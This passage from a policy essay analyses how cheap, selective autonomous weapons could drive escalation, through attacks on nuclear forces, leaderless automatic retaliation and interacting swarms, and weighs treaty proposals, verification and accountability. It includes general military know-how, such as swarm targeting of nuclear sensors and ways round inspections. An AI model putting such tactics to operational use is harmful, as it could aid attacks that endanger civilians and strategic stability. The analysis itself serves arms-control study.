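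Like autonomous weapons, shells and rifles can kill ten people or a hundred thousand, and ordinary wars have often grown without crossing a clear line. Nuclear weapons are the exception, so Russell's comparison with them makes this look peculiar to autonomous weapons. Autonomy does remove one obstacle to escalation. A government that wants to kill a thousand times as many people with soldiers has to call up reservists and move them to a border, which warns the other side and gives its own public a chance to object. Someone who already has a warehouse full of drones can skip those steps, though buying the drones may attract attention.

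Gradual escalation is also easier to reverse. Governments can reduce drone attacks as gradually as they increased them, but nobody knows how a government would go back to normal after using a nuclear weapon.

Victims can protect themselves by judging the total harm from all attacks so far instead of the latest attack alone, or by announcing in advance what they will respond to, such as any death on their own territory. But if they announce a number of deaths, the attacker learns how many people it can kill without consequences. Limits based on the kind of target or on a border are harder to exploit.

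### Cheap attacks on nuclear forces

A nuclear power has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. A government that doubts this has a reason to use its weapons before it loses them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

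Small drones carry too little explosive to break open a missile silo, but Altmann and Sauer point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that swarms could attack antennas, sensors, air intakes and command systems. They doubt that an attacker would be very confident of disarming an enemy this way, but they think the possibility alone would make nuclear powers more nervous and distrustful.

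Suppose a state has 100 nuclear launchers and an attack destroys each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is about 0.003%, and ten survive on average. Ten launchers could destroy several cities, so a rational government would not rely on such an attack. But a state that has lost 90 launchers, or fears it is about to, may not feel safe with only ten.

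Ukraine carried out the first large attack of this kind on 1 June 2025. Its security service had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries, and launched them near air bases as far away as Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them. The attack was selective, in that the drones struck parked aircraft and reportedly killed nobody. They were not fully autonomous. According to Ukraine, a pilot controlled each one through the Russian mobile phone network, and software could take over if the connection failed.

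Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to attacks on facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces sharply raised the risk of escalation. Putin told Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5 June, Russia launched 407 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, killing at least four people, and said it was replying to what it called Ukrainian terrorism. Three nights later it launched 479 drones.

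Russia's retaliation is hard to distinguish from the attacks it was already making. It had launched 472 drones, then a record, the night before the operation. The strike on the bombers therefore led, at most, to a week of slightly heavier attacks in a war that was already intensifying.

This is reassuring only up to a point. Russia keeps most of its ready nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not attack. It had been using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an obvious non-nuclear reason to attack them. Above all, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think that the drones were clearing the way for a nuclear attack. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft during a crisis, Russia could not have been so sure of that.

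An attack on early-warning radars might be more dangerous than one on bombers, because it leaves a government less able to detect incoming missiles. Ukrainian drones damaged such a radar at Armavir in southern Russia in May 2024, and American officials told Ukraine they were worried. The strike did not lead to a nuclear crisis either.

The simplest remedies are shelters, nets and more distant bases, and Russia moved many of its bombers farther from Ukraine. Using separate aircraft for nuclear and conventional missions would help more, but most countries can't afford it. The problem is worst for states with small nuclear arsenals. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more willing it will be to accept risky kinds of automation.

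### Retaliation that does not need a leader

The two Koreas show where that fear can lead. In September 2016, after North Korea's fifth nuclear test, South Korea announced a plan for "massive punishment and retaliation". Under the plan, if the North used a nuclear weapon, South Korean missiles and commandos would attack its leaders and the parts of Pyongyang where they might be hiding. A companion plan is to destroy the North's missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent.

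A law North Korea passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces, but if an attack endangers the command system, it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The law also permits a nuclear strike if North Korea judges that a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leaders is near. It does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the weapons if Kim were dead.

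Each side has a coherent reason for its position. South Korean planners believe that threatening to kill Kim will deter him, and perhaps that nobody would dare to launch without him. Kim believes his enemies might try to kill him, which seems far more reasonable now that the United States and Israel have killed Iran's supreme leader. Like Iran's promise of revenge, automatic retaliation lowers V for anyone who plans to kill Kim.

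Automatic retaliation can even calm a crisis. In 1985 the Soviet Union brought into service Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead. A small crew in a bunker still had to act, and would do so only after the system had lost contact with the leaders and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because they expected retaliation even if they waited and died.

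The danger is that an officer launches on a false alarm. Suppose an officer with authority to launch loses contact with the capital during a crisis. A decapitation strike would certainly cut the line and has a 1% chance of happening that day, while ordinary faults and jamming cut the line on 5% of days. The officer should then put the chance of a strike at about 17%. If the orders are to launch after losing contact, about five launches in six would be mistakes. Requiring evidence of a nuclear explosion, as Perimeter did, would prevent nearly all of these mistakes, but the officer would then not respond to a selective conventional attack, which causes no nuclear explosion.

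A ruler can hand the decision to officers or to machines. Horowitz and his co-authors expect automation to appeal to a regime that fears a coup, because it then needs to trust fewer people. North Korea fits that description well.

The most revealing test so far came in October 2024, when North Korea said that South Korean drones had flown over Pyongyang three times and scattered propaganda leaflets. It ordered artillery units to prepare to fire and blew up roads leading to the South, but did not attack. In November 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, with ordering the flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. If the charge is true, South Korea deliberately flew drones over the home city of a leader who had threatened nuclear retaliation for an attack on him. North Korea showed more restraint than its law on nuclear retaliation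 suggests, though it might have behaved differently if one of the drones had carried explosives.

Both sides have strengthened these arrangements since 2022. North Korea put its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023. It has reportedly since given an order for automatic retaliation that is more specific than the law, because it refers to Kim's assassination. In October 2024 South Korea created a strategic command to control the forces meant for the retaliation plan and displayed a bunker-destroying ballistic missile with a warhead of about eight tonnes. President Lee Jae-myung, elected in June 2025, wants better relations with the North but has kept the plan.

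In the Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia*, an American official who played in two exercises involving both China and North Korea concluded that either country "could go nuclear before giving up".

An assurance that a limited clash would not put Kim's life at risk could stop this process. South Korea could say that it would attack the leadership only after a nuclear strike on the South, which is close to its stated policy, but that promise is hard to believe when the South also has a plan for striking first. Hotlines would help an officer find out what had happened, but North Korea stopped answering the South's calls in April 2023.

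### Weapons that react to one another

Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms that face each other during a crisis. The software on each side has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or shooting first, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. A single error can therefore start an exchange of fire. Sunlight on metal may look like a rocket flame, or a drone may malfunction, and one side's weapons open fire by mistake. As Russell points out in the Future of Life Institute podcast, the other side's weapons then correctly identify a hostile attack and respond.

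At this point, commanders on each side have less information than their weapons do. They see the enemy shooting and their own forces shooting back, and both sides will probably believe the other started it.

Altmann and Sauer's best example of software driving other software out of control is from 2011, when two Amazon sellers used programs to price an out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's. Each rule made sense against a human competitor, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, until it reached $23.7 million.

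Retaliation can compound. If both sides answer each attack with 10% more force than they received, the force grows by 21% per round, and after 30 rounds it is about 300 times as large. At one round a day, leaders have a month to notice, but at one round every ten seconds they have five minutes. If both sides answer with 10% less force than they received, the fighting falls to about an eighth of its original level after ten rounds. Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on how strongly each side replies, and speed affects only how long people have to step in.

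Commanders could program their weapons to reply with less force, but they may fear that this would make them lose. They also can't fully test the outcome of a clash, because they don't have the enemy's software. Russell argues that a predictable weapon will lose to one that adapts, so an effective weapon has to be unpredictable. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that experience may not help much, because lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to their successors.

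During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including some caused by sunlight on clouds and by a training tape fed into a warning system. Missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so people had time to check and found the mistakes. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too fast. Altmann and Sauer stress that an exchange can impose these on everyone, but no authority can impose them on states at war.

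A "flash war" is less likely than the analogy with markets suggests, because prices can change in milliseconds, but a drone has to fly to its target, and a swarm can use only the weapons that someone has already armed and sent. The nearby drones would be gone after a few minutes, and whether the clash became a war would depend on whether people decided to send more. The speed argument is strongest where one side's first losses would be decisive, so its leaders feel they can't wait for an explanation. Altmann and Sauer note that the mechanism doesn't apply if only one side has such weapons.

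Leys works through several imaginary crises, and not all of them suggest that autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. In one, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia blames a software fault. Nobody can check this, but that may not matter, because the claim gives the United States a reason not to fight for its ally. A government that wants peace can accept the story of an accident even if it has doubts. But a state could also order an attack and blame the software afterwards.

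In a bleaker scenario from Leys, the United States sends autonomous attack submersibles into the South China Sea during a war with China, and both sides destroy each other's communication satellites. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received the news sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China walks out of the talks. The Americans can't promise to stop attacking because they can't reach their own weapons. Scharre raises the same problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast, asking, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" A timer that shuts a weapon down after a day or two would have saved the ceasefire in Leys's scenario, but it would also make the weapon somewhat less useful militarily.

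Another safeguard is to keep machines from getting too close to each other. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols even if China rejects them or agrees and then cheats.

### When the loss of a drone calms a crisis

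In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, uses these events to introduce an argument that drones limit escalation. Shooting down a drone kills nobody, so it provokes less anger, and the drone's owner has less need to prevent another shootdown.

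Lin-Greenberg tested this on 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

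| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to enter Katunia to recover wreckage or bodies | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Seven teams are too few for ordinary statistics, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, there would be a one in 35 chance that they were exactly the three that lost a crew. In a survey of 158 American officers, respondents also wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot was rescued.

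The players who lost a drone joked about it, and one asked where to bury the survivors, but they still took the attack seriously. One team wanted fighter escorts for later flights and threatened force if it happened again, and another planned a show of force.

The experiment shows how people react to losing a drone, while the claim about selective weapons concerns how they react to being hit by one. Restraint after the loss of a machine is weak evidence of how a government would respond if a drone killed one of its generals. It does suggest that the attacker could lose drones on the way to the target without feeling a need to retaliate.

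Restraint can also invite more attacks. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players were more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected little retaliation, though he acknowledges that repeated losses could eventually provoke a harsher response. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force. Leys expects drone patrols to make crises more common but less dangerous, and the two effects could cancel out. For example, two incidents that each have a 10% chance of starting a war produce a 19% chance of at least one war, while ten incidents with a 2% chance each produce an 18% chance.

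Drones may also make promises to defend allies less credible. Leys imagines the United States replacing its soldiers on the South Korean border with robots. The soldiers could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war, and the loss of robots would not have that effect.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought the first large drone battle between nuclear powers. On 7 May 2025 India bombed nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir in response to the murder of 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan said it shot down five Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losing some. Over the next two days, both sides turned to drones. India sent Israeli-made Harops, relatives of the Harpy, against Pakistani air defences and said it had hit a radar at Lahore. India accused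 Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan struck Indian bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

Lin-Greenberg argues in a later book, summarised in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". The two days in May fit this description. Each government could show its public that it was hitting back without sending pilots across the border. A lost drone also left no prisoner to bargain over, whereas in the February 2019 crisis Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles while Pakistan held him.

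But adding smaller steps between peace and full-scale war also makes escalation easier. The drones did not stop the missile strikes of 10 May, and India's attacks on radars probably made those strikes easier. The drones also reached cities far from the border that earlier crises had mostly spared. No one knows whether the missiles would have come sooner without the drones. The episode is fair evidence that nuclear powers can exchange hundreds of drones without losing control, but it gives little reason to think the exchange made them safer.

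### Wargames with machines on both sides

In 2020 the research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which includes a wargame set in a future East Asia full of autonomous systems. China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, gives an account of the moves:

| Move | Losses |
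|---|---|
| The United States cuts off a Chinese aircraft carrier from China's AI decision system | None |
| Japan and the United States hold exercises with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy, and China only watches | None |
| On AI advice, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffles the Americans, and the blockade fails | None |
| China attacks shipping with submarines | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship |
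| China shoots down the aircraft hunting its submarines | Uncrewed aircraft |
| Japan and the United States sink a Chinese submarine | The first deaths |
| China fires missiles at both fleets, which withdraw, and China declares victory | Ships damaged, more deaths |

The Americans said that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the sequence of moves suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The American players didn't understand the purpose of a blockade that an AI had suggested, and China treated attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk until its opponents killed a submarine crew. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's results, because losing machines provoked little retaliation by itself. But these losses also gave China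 little reason to stop, and the serious escalation came with the first deaths.

RAND's analysts think escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves. A government that fears losing might therefore reject it. Players also used their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. RAND also found that allies might not see replacing crewed systems as a weaker commitment, which is weak evidence against Leys's worry about robots in Korea.

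This was a single game with no comparison group, so other players might have ended it differently. Lin-Greenberg's design isolates one cause but stops after one move, so it leaves out the long chain of reactions that matters most here.

Most newer war games use AI as an adviser or a stand-in for leaders, and offer little evidence about weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models playing the same roles in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but differed on particular actions and on how much violence was appropriate, and the results depended on the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate.

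*Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*, from Harvard's Davis Center, describes a simulation in which players had 50 seconds to stop an automated launch they had not ordered. They could not recall a missile once it had left, so one player had to cancel each system by hand while others asked whether Russia and China could see what was happening and how to tell them it was an error. The designers wrote the malfunction into the story, so the game doesn't show how likely one is. It does show that, besides stopping the weapon, players have to convince the other side that the launch was an error.

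### Which of these dangers depend on selectivity

Some of the dangers would disappear if the weapon stayed cheap but could no longer choose its targets, and others would shrink if it stayed selective but became so expensive that only a few rich states owned it.

| Danger | Cheap weapon that cannot choose | Selective weapon that few can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties that rise in small steps | Remains, as with artillery | Remains, but money limits the growth |
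| Attacks on nuclear forces | Mostly disappears, since the weapon must hit aircraft or radars | Remains, as with accurate missiles |
| Retaliation that does not need a leader | Mostly disappears | Remains, as in Korea |
| Weapons that react to one another | Remains | Remains if the weapons act on their own |

Selectivity adds most to the risk of escalation when a state fears a decapitation strike against its leaders. It matters somewhat less in attacks on nuclear forces, because their equipment is easier to recognise than a person. It matters little in clashes between machines, which escalate because they are fast and no person can call a halt. Where escalation comes from rising casualties, selectivity helps the attacker keep each step small and defensible, but scale matters more.

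Leaders had good reason to fear decapitation by missiles and crewed aircraft before cheap drones existed, but cheap drones increase the number of possible attackers. A government that fears one rich enemy knows whom to watch and call. If a militia or a third country could also kill a leader with a drone, a retaliation plan written in advance might target the wrong state. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war, in which an outsider sets two nuclear powers against each other, and they worried about it mainly because other countries might acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea's law calls for strikes on the source of the provocation and its command, which requires someone in Pyongyang to still know who attacked.

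## Rules that would reduce the risk

The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that an army cannot aim at combatants or whose effects it cannot limit. That rule does not address the danger Russell describes, because drones that hit enemy soldiers and spare everyone else comply with it, and those drones are also the ones that make an attack most tempting. In the invented numbers used earlier, switching from a crude weapon to a selective one raised the highest chance of punishment an attacker could accept from 7.5% to 20%. A rule that made every army switch would have the same effect.

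The UN Charter forbids states to attack one another, however accurate their weapons, so a peacetime drone strike on a foreign minister is already illegal. States have broken that rule with few consequences, as the killing of Khamenei showed, and another general prohibition would probably work no better. A new rule would reduce the risk only if it changed a term of the attack inequality, by making the weapons more expensive (K), their use more shameful (H and R), or punishment more likely (q).

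The text that governments have been drafting in Geneva does little of this. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems worked on it under the CCW from 2024 to 2026. The definition in its *Rolling text* (2025) is close to the one used here, a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. But its prohibitions cover weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which is roughly what the law already forbids. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that these paragraphs "largely reiterate existing international humanitarian law".

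### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes adding two provisions to a treaty. One would forbid autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and air-defence radars. A school or a petrol station can become a lawful target if soldiers use it, but its nature is civilian, so the second provision would never allow an autonomous weapon to attack it. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks at a petrol station. Its use would have broken this rule even if the Russian army had good reason to think that Ukrainian troops refuelled there.

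The restriction on objects also closes a loophole. Without it, an attacker could order a drone to destroy a particular car and deny having targeted the driver.

The ban would work mainly through stigma, and so through H and R. Like the nuclear taboo, the rule would apply to a kind of weapon, so killing one general with an autonomous drone would break it as clearly as killing a thousand villagers. It would also provide the threshold that Russell finds missing. "No machine chooses a person" is nearly as simple as "no gas", Schelling's example of a rule that holds.

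Some people in the arms industry and the military already object to letting machines decide to kill. Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology quotes the chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, who in 2016 called it "fundamentally wrong" to leave such decisions to machines. Paul Selva, then the second most senior American military officer, told Congress something similar a year later.

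But the ban would not cover several of the dangers described earlier. It would still allow autonomous attacks on nuclear forces, because bombers and early-warning radars are military by nature. It would also allow killing a leader with a remotely piloted drone or a crewed aircraft.

Armies object that jamming may leave them a choice between autonomous weapons and none, and that a machine may hit the right person more often than a frightened soldier does. The first objection has a fairly good answer, because tanks, guns and radars would remain lawful targets. So, on the GGE's definition, would anything a human selects before the drone locks on and flies the last stretch alone, which is how Russia and Ukraine have mostly used machine vision so far. This depends on the definition, and the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken it or narrow its scope. The claim about accuracy may become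 true, but it concerns harm to bystanders. The ban is meant to stop people from using accurate weapons too readily, so it has to forbid some accurate ones.

### A minimum size and payload

In late 2019 Tegmark invited advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. The discussion seemed to be making no progress until the group considered a compromise, a treaty that would forbid only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload.

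The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is a precedent for such rules. After an engineer in Russia developed musket ammunition that burst inside its victim, the country's diplomats feared an arms race in inhumane bullets and called a conference. In the declaration, the governments that took part renounced exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell writes that the ban still holds, at least approximately.

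A minimum size would raise K. At $500 a drone, the $25 million order in *Slaughterbots* would kill about 5,000 people if one drone in ten succeeded. If the limit made the smallest legal weapon cost as much as a Shahed, about $35,000, the same money would buy 714, and about 71 would get through. Each would carry a much bigger warhead and could kill more than one person, but it would also kill more bystanders, which raises H. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none would need to fear that a rival was secretly getting ahead in those.

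The effect of a minimum payload rule depends on where the minimum is set. Russell's hypothetical palm-sized quadcopter would carry three grams of explosive, so almost any minimum would forbid it. The Turkish Kargu-2 carries about 1.4 kilograms, so a 400-gram minimum would allow it, although it is easily powerful enough to kill a person.

Size is easier to check than autonomy, because anyone can weigh a captured drone or read a sales brochure. But under a ban on small autonomous weapons, inspectors would still have to establish that a small drone chose its own target. A ban on all small armed drones would avoid this problem, but it would also outlaw the piloted drones that Russia and Ukraine make by the million, and neither country would agree to that.

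Russell considers the compromise better than nothing but far from ideal. Governments that signed it would accept that machines may decide whom to kill, as long as the machines are big enough, and the stigma against such machines would disappear. Manufacturers would press for lower limits, and a black market would probably grow. Russell thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. Soldiers may not even use in war the irritant gases that many countries let their police use at home. A supporter of the compromise can reply that the St Petersburg rule has lasted more than 150 years although it was not simple either, since an army could lawfully kill the same soldier with a larger shell.

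### Classing swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn would put armed, fully autonomous swarms in the same legal category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, partly because the swarms cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn proposes that the United States first declare this its official position.

Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would directly forbid little. Kallenborn thinks the two treaties that keep such weapons off the seabed and out of space would then cover swarms, because neither defines the term precisely. Keeping swarms off the seabed might protect the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Most of the effect would come through q and R. Governments already have agencies, export controls and response plans for weapons of mass destruction, and Kallenborn notes that the use of these weapons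 can radically change how the public feels about going to war. A victim's allies might punish a swarm attack that they would otherwise ignore.

How strongly governments should respond depends on the attack. Kallenborn thinks ten thousand drones launched at civilians might justify military intervention, while two drones launched at a military base in an existing war probably would not. Kallenborn doubts anyone could set an exact threshold between these cases, and wants governments to prepare sanctions and other responses short of force.

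The label "weapon of mass destruction" is therefore weakest where selective weapons tempt attackers most. A killing by one or two drones would fall below its threshold, while a massacre by ten thousand would cause outrage whatever the weapons were called. One scholar counted twenty definitions of the term in use within the American government alone, and adding another category might make it still vaguer. If the threat of harsher punishment fails to deter an attack, it also makes the resulting war worse. Kallenborn could answer that governments write their rules for responding before a crisis, when they have time to debate these problems, and that without the label they would have to improvise.

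### Controls on supply

Export controls work best on things that few companies make and few civilians want. Kallenborn would extend them to swarms but explains in the same essay why this is hard. Bard College researchers had found 171 types of military drones across 95 countries, and anyone could buy a basic drone in an electronics shop or print one. To turn drones into a swarm, a buyer needs software and hardware that let them share information, and enough money to keep developing them. The computer in the drones at Zaporizhzhia was also a commercial product.

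Controls raise K, which matters much less for a small attack than for a large one. With V at 10, H at 1 and R at 40, tripling K from 1 to 3 lowers the highest acceptable chance of punishment from 20% to 15%, which would hardly affect an assassin's decision. For the 900,000 drones needed to match the lower estimate for Hiroshima, the price would rise from $450 million to $1.35 billion, and the buyer would also have to find sellers for a very conspicuous order.

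It therefore makes sense to check the size of orders. Sellers could report unusually large orders of drone motors or flight computers, much as chemical companies report sales of chemicals that can be made into nerve agents. But large farms and delivery companies would also place large orders, and a state with its own factories could ignore the system. Supply controls can prevent armed groups from mounting a mass attack, but not Russia, China or the United States.

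### Agreements on incidents

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had been harassing each other for years, signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It forbade captains to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, and officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. Neither side needed inspectors, because a captain can see when another ship is aiming at his own.

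In an agreement on autonomous weapons, governments could promise to keep armed swarms a certain distance apart, limit how long a weapon stays active, and tell each other quickly about a malfunction. Kallenborn also wants them to share methods for operating such systems safely. This is the easiest proposal for Russia and the United States to accept because neither would have to give up a weapon.

Better communication would make limited attacks look safer, because it lowers R, the attacker's average loss from punishment. In the earlier example, one retaliation in a hundred grew into a war, R was about 52, and an attack was worthwhile if the chance of punishment was below 15%. If better communication cut the risk of war to one in a thousand retaliations, R would fall to about 16 and the limit would rise to 50%. Wars would still become rarer unless punished attacks became ten times as common.

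The problem does not arise for accidents, since nobody weighs the costs of an attack that nobody ordered. An agreement should therefore make it easy to explain a malfunction and hard to pass off a deliberate strike as one. This would require evidence, such as a record of the drone's orders that the other side could examine.

### How anyone could check

Kallenborn observes that autonomy exists mainly in code, so inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons from satellite photographs as they can missile silos. The same airframe, camera and computer can relay pictures to a pilot or, after a software change, choose targets. The airframe may have come from a company that sells to farmers and film crews.

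Inspectors could ask to read the code, but armies would refuse to show a rival how their software recognises a tank, since the rival could then learn to fool it. Even if inspectors could read the code, it might not show whether the weapon attacks people, because a neural network contains no line telling it to do so. Inspectors would have to run the network on many images and see what it selects.

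Random inspections would help if forbidden software were already on the drones when they were inspected. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has secretly loaded forbidden software onto 500 of them. An inspector who examines 60 drones picked at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500. But if the army keeps the software on a memory stick until war breaks out, inspecting every drone beforehand would not reveal it.

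For this reason Kallenborn focuses on how a weapon receives permission to fire. A control system could require an identified operator to approve each attack. The firing circuit could also be "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to the computer that steers the drone, so changing the steering software could not make the weapon fire. An inspector could examine such a circuit without learning how the drone recognises targets. But the approval has to reach the drone, and armies want autonomy precisely because jamming can block such signals. An owner could also remove the safeguard after the inspectors left.

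Evidence after an attack is often better than anything an inspector could find in a warehouse.

| What investigators find | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no fibre-optic cable to a pilot | Nobody could steer the drone | It flew to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and a list of objects to attack | The drone chose its target | The software only kept it locked on to a target that a person had chosen |
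| Stored photographs of particular faces | The drone was hunting individuals | Somebody planted the images |
| Far more drones in the air than the attacker has pilots | Most flew without pilots | They followed preset routes |

None of these clues is proof by itself, but together they can be convincing, as they were in Zaporizhzhia. Since small attacks leave less evidence than large ones, a ban would be hardest to enforce against a single assassination.

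Russell, who worked for more than a decade on verification for the treaty banning nuclear tests, still wants a total ban. A rule that nobody can fully verify may be worth having because secrecy limits how a government that cheats can use its weapons. An army that hides its autonomous weapons can't advertise them, export them openly or train whole brigades to use them. The St Petersburg Declaration, for example, never had inspectors. But governments keep such promises most easily when they would gain little by cheating, and an army fighting under heavy jamming might gain a lot.

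### How far the biological precedent goes

Russell uses Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons as his example of a powerful state giving up a weapon out of self-interest. Nixon did not wait for any other country, and Britain helped start the talks that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Part of the argument applies to autonomous weapons. The country with the best aircraft, ships and missiles has the most to lose when a poor opponent can buy something nearly as deadly.

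Nixon, however, gave up weapons that American commanders hardly wanted. Germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Drones destroy vehicles in Ukraine every day, and no other weapon does the same job as cheaply. Germ weapons also carried more stigma in 1969 than drones do now, because governments had banned the use of germs and poison gas in war in 1925.

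Cheating on a ban could also do more military harm with autonomous weapons than with biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted 20 years later. The United States lost little by this because it had never planned to win a war with such weapons. An army that gave up autonomous weapons while its enemy secretly kept them might lose battles.

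The comparison works better for tiny autonomous weapons that hunt people. No army is known to depend on them, so a government could give them up today and lose about as little as Nixon did when he gave up germ weapons. That is a stronger argument for the Red Cross proposal or a minimum size than for a ban on every autonomous weapon, and it gets weaker with each successful test over Ukraine.

### Who is responsible when no human saw the target

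A jammed drone may choose its target when no person can see that target any longer. Lawyers disagree about who is to blame for a wrongful death in that case.

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, while other governments see a gap because the law places duties on states and people, not machines. Defenders of existing law argue that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for it, including for the checks they made beforehand. Russell reports a version of this argument, in which the person who launched the attack either meant the harm or was careless, and criminal law has long dealt with both.

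Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds the gap in responsibility in cases of carelessness. International criminal law generally requires intent connected with a particular attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while out of contact will probably never face trial. The experts' latest report covers human control before and during use, but once jamming starts, the only human control left is what people did before launch. At that point they had trained the software to recognize a category of target, but nobody had seen the actual target. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Box V* (2026), welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but that principle does not identify the person who is responsible.

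The accountability gap looks real but fairly narrow. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a particular officer meant it, so the main difficulty is putting individuals on trial. Even at Zaporizhzhia, if the operators deliberately sent a drone to attack a civilian petrol station, they could be prosecuted for a war crime whoever died there, though Russia might argue that the station supplied the army. Genuine software errors would usually go unpunished, as most honest mistakes by people do.

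The dispute is about errors, so it matters less for escalation than one might expect. When a drone kills exactly the person its owner named, the intent is clear, and the problem is to find out who gave the order. The draft's provisions on traceability (records that let investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to attack) would help with that by raising q. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants to make the companies that build these weapons liable, which the draft does not do. Liability would raise K, since companies would charge for the risk or stay out of the market, at least in countries whose courts could reach them.

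### Geneva, November 2026

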